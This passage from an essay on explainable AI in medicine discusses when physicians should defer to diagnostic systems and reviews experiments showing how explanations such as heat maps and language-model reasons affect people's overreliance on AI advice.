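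Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. She can't solve it just by choosing the narrowest group, because narrow groups contain few cases. Suppose only 10 of the portable images came from patients known to have old scars, and the system was right about 6 of them. Its true accuracy in that group could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The narrow group matches her patient better, but that range is too wide to help her much, and the more precise figure for the broad group may not apply to her patient.

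Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe two problems with relying on a track record when people and AI systems work together. A good overall score can hide failures in particular groups. Researchers also calculate the score afterwards, from cases whose answers they know, so someone deciding a new case can't tell from it whether to rely on the system or on herself. Ferrario and colleagues still defend computational reliabilism, but they want assessments of reliability to include results for relevant subgroups, tests under the conditions where people will use the system, and monitoring after each update.

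Even the right group can differ between where a system is tested and where it is used. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had done well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. The mismatches don't necessarily mean Watson was wrong, because treatment standards differ between countries, but a hospital in Copenhagen still couldn't rely on the American figures. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

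The physician couldn't learn any of this from a heat map. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that she needs the kind of "institutional explanation" that Hatherley and colleagues also recommend, which gives her reasons to rely on the system in her own setting. The institutions behind the system would have to disclose the assumptions built into it, how they measured its accuracy, how it should work in practice, and how they check for bias and failures. Theunissen and Browning think that neither an accuracy score nor a post hoc explanation means much to a medical professional without this background. This seems right about the score, because a physician who knows only that the figure is 90% can't tell whether it covers portable scanners. It seems less true of some explanations, since she could recognise a metal marker as a bad reason without knowing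 anything about the institution.

### When the user disagrees with the system

The physician thinks the shadow is a scar. There is a simple argument that she should ignore her own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls it the track-record argument: if a source is right more often than she is, she will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in her own reasons can only lower her accuracy. Philosophers use the term preemptionism for the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons.

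Suppose that the physician is right about 80% of shadows and the system about 90%, that each has only two possible answers, cancer or scar, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both right | 720 |
| Only the system right | 180 |
| Only the physician right | 80 |
| Both wrong | 20 |

They disagree about 260 patients, and the system is right about 180 of those, or 69%. If she has to choose one answer, she should choose the system's, as the track-record argument implies, but she shouldn't be 90% confident in it. When they agree, she can be about 97% confident. So her own opinion still matters even though it is less reliable than the system's.

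The 69% holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they tend to find the same images hard and are both wrong about 80 patients, the system will be right in 120 of their 140 disagreements, or 86%. A hospital could measure the real figure by reviewing past disagreements.

Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because a system's success can lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. A human expert may also hesitate or contradict herself, which warns listeners that she is unsure, and many AI systems give no such signs. Lange argues instead that an output should be added to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, a user should normally defer to a system that is known to be better, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

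- The question lies outside the area where people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A person or another system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

If the physician finds an X-ray from six years ago with the same shadow on it, she can reconsider the system's recommendation without knowing how the system reached it. The system's record came from reading single images, so it doesn't show how often the system is right about a shadow that hasn't changed in six years.

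Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism than it first appears. If none of the four situations applies, the user defers, and a physician who is right less often than the system doesn't count as a similarly reliable authority. Yet in the example, her disagreement with the system over the same image should reduce her confidence from 90% to 69%. That drop may make no difference if she can only choose between a biopsy and no biopsy, but it might if she could also order another scan first.

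### Decisions shared with a patient

Holm accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because tests have shown it to be accurate, but argues that accuracy isn't enough to justify this when doctor and patient make the decision together. In an example Holm takes from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It lists the side effects to expect, but nobody can tell her why this is more likely to succeed than a less drastic operation. Holm argues that the doctor therefore can't give her the information that a shared decision requires.

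Durán and Jongsma think worries of this sort are mostly about a lack of choice. In their view, a system should rank several suitable treatments, and the doctor or the system should add the risks and side effects of each, so that the patient can choose according to her own values. The doctor has to be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but not how the algorithm ranked them.

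That would meet much of the need, but a bare ranking leaves out what the system counted as success. If it ranked the treatments by expected years of life, a patient who cares more about avoiding major surgery could reasonably prefer the second on the list. The developers could tell her doctor how the system ranks treatments without explaining any individual output. Other information would require an explanation of her own result. For example, if the system had responded to signs of an inherited risk, she and her sister might both want a genetic test.

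The doctor may also run out of time to explain. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models an explanation as a search for something the listener already understands and the explainer can connect to the new idea. If the explainer has N connected concepts, shares K of them with the listener, and tries them in no particular order, the expected number of attempts is N/(K + 1). With 1,000 concepts, it takes an average of 100 attempts if 9 are shared and 10 if 99 are shared. Even honest and patient people may therefore sensibly give up and rely on trust. Good doctors don't try concepts at random, so the model probably exaggerates the difficulty for them, but it still suggests that a strict duty to explain would sometimes deprive patients of good advice.

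### From accurate systems to better decisions

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) challenges the Validation View by disputing the usual argument for it, that accurate systems lead to better results for patients. In high-risk settings, a person normally makes the final decision, so the results depend on what that person does with the output. Buijsman questions whether reliability justifies using the system, but doesn't deny that it can justify belief.

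In one experiment that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They then saw the answer of a system that was right 86% of the time, and they could revise their own. Their final answers were 53.9% correct, compared with 55.5% for people without the system. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, although always copying it would have made them 86% correct.

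People can also rely on a system too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Those whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They spent less time on the task, apparently because the better system made them less careful.

These findings show that a hospital can't predict its patients' outcomes from the system's accuracy alone, but they don't show that accurate systems usually fail to help. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI systems often did better than people alone, although on average they did no better than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, the argument from results gives no reason to reject it. A hospital could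 find out whether a system improves outcomes by testing the physicians and the system together, much as a drug trial tests a drug on patients.

Buijsman advises against systems that give the final answer and leave a person to check it. One alternative is a system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests which conditions to consider and which tests would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis entirely by the test results. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read the images independently, and patients had further tests if either one flagged a possible cancer. This took less of the radiologists' time than the usual two readings and found more cancers. In a third arrangement, a health insurer's system approved straightforward claims and sent the rest to employees, who judged them without seeing its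 output.

The physician's system recommends the biopsy itself, an arrangement Buijsman would avoid. It could instead suggest looking for an earlier X-ray. She would then find the six-year-old image and could explain her decision to the patient by showing him that the shadow hasn't changed.

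## What explanations do to people's trust in AI advice

A hospital could find out whether explanations help its physicians by showing half of them the biopsy recommendation alone and the other half the same recommendation with the coloured patch and line of text. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments of this kind. On most tasks, explanations have done little to help people tell right advice from wrong, and in some experiments they led people to accept more of both. Explanations have helped most when people could use them to check the answer quickly.

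### How researchers measure reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers use cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong, and count how often people follow the right advice and how often they follow the wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call the rate for wrong advice overreliance. Researchers also have to allow for guessing, because on a question with two possible answers, someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin will still agree with about half of its wrong advice.

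Suppose a system advises a physician on 100 shadows, each of which is either cancer or a scar, and is right about 80 of them. Explanations might change her decisions like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice she follows (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Times she agrees with the system | 68 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 68 + 4 = 72 |

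With explanations, she agrees with the system 16 more times but makes no more correct decisions, because she follows right advice eight more times and wrong advice eight more times. Her overreliance rises from 40% to 80%. A hospital that measured only how often she agreed with the system, or how much she said she trusted it, would probably think the explanations had worked.

Better accuracy can be misleading too. If she stopped looking at the X-rays and agreed every time, she would make 80 correct decisions instead of 72 but catch none of the system's mistakes. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, suggest that something similar may have happened in several experiments where explanations seemed to help. The systems in those experiments were much more accurate than the participants, and participants with explanations still did no better than the system alone. Many researchers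 therefore look for complementary performance, where a person with the system does better than either does alone.

Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for these measurements. Hatherley and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations, which gave no insight into a recommendation, could produce about as much self-reported trust as real ones. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment with 199 people that tested ways to make people think harder about advice, such as making them wait before seeing the explanation. These methods reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that they also made people reject more correct advice, and that participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

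Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the system predicts that both will repay, and only one does. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she relied on the system when it was more likely than she was to be right. This standard is fairer to her but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate both probabilities. The usual rates still work for comparing groups of people who see the same cases, but no group should be expected to score perfectly.

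### Experiments up to 2024

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the system were about equally accurate, so that participants couldn't improve just by agreeing with it more. Participants judged whether a text was positive or negative, or answered logic questions. The explanations were either highlighted words in the text or a written argument. Fok and Weld report that people who saw explanations did better than either people or the system alone, but so did people who saw only the system's answers and its confidence in them. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanations, even ones written by people, seemed to make participants accept more advice whether it was right or wrong.

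Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. People with AI systems did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI systems divide up a task.

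Whether people or the system did better alone mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people alone managed 55%. People using the system reached 69%, so they would have done better by always following its advice. With pictures of birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people using the system reached 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system, which would mean that the people who most need advice have the most trouble using it well.

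Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. The overall pattern was much the same. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with an effect size of -0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the system gave an explanation.

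This association doesn't show that explanations have started to work. The researchers warn that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. People with AI advice would also do better than people alone if explanations just made them agree more often with a system that was better than they were. The researchers report the association only for gains over people alone, not for the comparison with the better of the person and the AI, each working alone.

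### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

Explanations can help a lot on a few tasks even if they help little on average over many. In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. All saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from an AI system. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the system had detected possible defects.

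Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective boards a worker rejects and the share of good boards she approves. It was 96.3% with heat maps and 88.6% without. The heat maps did what an explanation should do, because workers who had them followed more of the right advice (98.6% against 93.5%) and overruled more of the wrong advice (96.9% against 86.4%).

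In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% for radiologists who saw heat maps as well as the system's score, and 79.1% for those who saw only the score. Hatherley and colleagues cite this 4.7-point gain in defence of post hoc explanations, but their wording implies that it is a gain over the system working alone. The system alone reached 82.2%, only 1.6 points below the radiologists with heat maps. No radiologists worked without the system, so the experiment doesn't show how much either kind of advice improved on their own judgement.

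Hatherley and colleagues also quote the conclusion that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. That was true of the factory workers but not of the radiologists, who overruled 50.8% of the wrong outputs with heat maps and 57.7% without. The published rates imply that the system was right about 45 of the 50 images, and that an average radiologist's results were roughly these:

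| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 45) | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| Wrong advice overruled (of 5) | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct answers (of 50) | 35.5 | 39.5 |

Each radiologist saw only five wrong outputs, so the drop from 2.9 to 2.5 may be due to chance. The gain of about four correct answers came from following more of the right advice. Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heat maps didn't help them find more. False alarms fell from about 14 to about 10 in the 43 X-rays without a lesion. This is a benefit, since a false alarm can send a healthy patient for another scan, but it isn't evidence that radiologists can use heat maps to catch a system's mistakes.

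In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Senoner and colleagues point out that the participants also saw systematically biased models, which may have reduced their trust in the advice. But a main purpose of explanations is to expose biased models, so a small gain under those conditions is discouraging.

### The effort of checking

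A factory worker shown a heat map over one corner of a circuit board can quickly compare that corner with a picture of a faultless board, but a radiologist shown a heat map over a spot on a scan still has to decide whether the spot is a lesion. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this kind of difference explains many of the earlier failures. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they could lose if it is wrong, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

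Five experiments with 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated system that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the system was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would discover the mistake.

The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, and no clear difference at 25 by 25, but it reduced overreliance at 50 by 50. The researchers then replaced the path with written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same information but take far more work to use. People with written directions accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants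 accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly instead of one cent.

People therefore overrely on AI for reasons beyond laziness or blind faith in machines. Reading a long argument to check the answer to a reading question can take as long as reading the original passage, so it can be sensible not to bother. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visibly bad explanation. The physician may see a patch over the shadow whether the system is right or wrong, and then she couldn't find the mistake from the patch however hard she tried.

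### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve people's decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Finding a path through a large maze can take a long time, but checking a proposed path only requires tracing it. Similarly, someone who asks where Einstein was born can verify the answer from one highlighted sentence in a trusted source. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't verify that the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning.

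Fok and Weld support their thesis with 29 results from earlier papers. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people who saw explanations did better than either people alone or the system alone. In 21 of the other 24, people who saw explanations did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the system's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

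The factory experiment fits Fok and Weld's thesis well. The radiologists' results are harder to reconcile with it, because their accuracy improved even though a heat map doesn't let them verify that a spot is a lesion. Fok and Weld could reply that accuracy improved mainly because the radiologists agreed more often with a system that was usually right.

An experiment on hiring suggests that an explanation can do harm even when it gives people a way to check the advice. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as grades and English skills, had affected each rating. When a rating was too low, so were the bars. The chart might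 show English counting against an applicant whose CV described her as fluent, so a careful reader could have noticed that something was wrong.

The charts had the opposite effect. Participants who saw them felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they stayed closer to its inaccurate ratings than participants without charts. The charts made little difference when the ratings were accurate. Perhaps comparing five bars with a CV took too much effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. The charts may also have been persuasive simply because they gave specific reasons, since a vague feeling that a rating is too low is harder to act on when the rating comes with five reasons.

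There is also evidence that explanations can help without verifying anything. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recorded 26 people thinking aloud as they predicted strangers' incomes and classified short biographies. Explanations that showed how much each feature counted toward the system's prediction increased overreliance. Participants did better when the system instead showed two similar cases from its training data, with its prediction and the correct answer for each. They then outperformed both people working alone and the system alone.

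A user can't verify a prediction about one person's income from the incomes of two strangers, but if the system was wrong about one of the strangers, the user has a reason to doubt it here. We would expect this from the likelihood-ratio account of explanations, because such examples should look worse in cases where the system tends to fail. The result supports Guo and colleagues' objection to Fok and Weld's thesis, but only weakly, because the experiment had 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning.

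### Leaving out part of the explanation on purpose

Designers can also deliberately omit part of an explanation so that users have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. The partial explanations reduced people's overreliance on incorrect suggestions, though the results varied with task difficulty and with how much people enjoyed effortful thinking.

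Suppose, for example, that a system recommends a route with links of length 4, 3 and 6, and gives the total as 12. A user shown the whole sum may accept it at a glance, while one shown only the 4 and the 3 has to find the last length herself and may then notice that the total is 13.

She can do this because the missing number is on her screen. The physician can't complete the line about the irregular edge this way, because the rest of that explanation is inside the network. A hospital could still use the idea by having the system mark the shadow and prompt her to describe its edge before showing its own description. She would then have to look at the edge, and any disagreement between the two descriptions would be obvious.

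Such designs may not help everyone equally. The interventions in *To Trust or to Think* most helped people who already liked thinking hard, and they may need the least help. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested such strategies in single sessions. With repeated use, a physician who has to describe 40 edges a day might soon start typing "irregular" without looking.

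### Language models' reasons for wrong answers

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how much a language model's fluent arguments for wrong answers mislead readers who can also look at the evidence. They had 208 people evaluate the model's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose to use the verdict or do more research.

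Everyone saw the verdict and a figure for the model's certainty, and could open two documents that the model had relied on. One group also read the model's reasons for the verdict. Another read an account of what had made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. The results were:

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
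| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups differed so little in how often they used the verdicts that the differences could be chance. The explanations mainly affected how much people read. Participants with explanations read less of the evidence and made decisions of about the same quality. This could count as saving effort, but it could also be a risk, because people who stop opening the documents will miss anything the model misreports. Some participants wrote that they had found errors in the model's logic by reading its explanations. Participants faced no penalty for doing more research, so people in a hurry might accept more of the wrong verdicts than they did.

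Warren and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the system. Those who trusted it more tended to use its verdicts more, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people. They also tended to use the explanations more and the documents less. The link between trust and use is uncertain, because the paper reports a positive correlation overall but a negative one within each of the three groups, and these results are hard to reconcile.

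Lack and colleagues are more worried about explanations from language models, especially the reasoning that chatbots display before they answer. Users often see only a summary of this reasoning, or a label such as "evaluating". Lack and colleagues argue that such displays make a program seem able to weigh evidence, and therefore like something a person could defer to. On their account, this isn't enough to make people defer; they do so when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. People know that other people can think, for example, but they don't ask just anyone to calculate a dose of medicine.

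Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment of their own, and they accept that showing a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make people defer to it more. The fact-checking experiment doesn't support such a strong recommendation, since people who read the model's reasons were not significantly more likely to accept its wrong verdicts.

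However, those participants had the evidence one click away, on the same page. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources, and Lack and colleagues cite a figure of less than 1% for Google's AI summaries. Model-written reasons may be fairly harmless when the evidence is next to them and much more misleading when readers have to look for it. The fact-checking experiment didn't test this, because every group had access to the documents.

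### Lay people and experts

Most of these participants were online workers or students, and physicians might respond differently. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with beginners from an online job site, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. In the hiring experiment, about 40% of participants reported recruiting experience, and the researchers found no sign that this experience changed the effect of the charts. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite a study of child welfare workers in which less experienced staff followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior staff more often investigated the case further themselves.

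Expertise can also make people put too much weight on whether an explanation looks right. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend image classifiers. For each one, participants saw a saliency map and a score for its fidelity to the classifier. The researchers invented both, so they could pair a sensible-looking map with a very low score, such as 0.05, or a senseless one with a very high score, such as 0.95. They told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate.

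When the classifiers classified chest X-rays, the doctors' recommendations depended on whether the map highlighted the medically relevant area, even if its fidelity was very low. The students didn't know which area was relevant and tended to go by the fidelity score, although not all of the results for lay people were statistically significant. In another task, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The students then judged the butterfly maps the way the doctors had judged the X-ray maps, so the doctors' habit seems to come from knowing the subject and not from anything specific to medicine.

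Neither group used the maps well. A map with a fidelity of 0.05 gives almost no information about the classifier, so the doctors shouldn't have been reassured when one looked sensible. Nor should such a map have put the students off, since a classifier can be excellent even when the explanation of it is poor. Both groups would have done better to ignore these maps and rely on the 97%. The doctors could see the fidelity score and still judged by how the map looked, so a hospital would probably do better to withhold low-fidelity maps than to show them with a warning.
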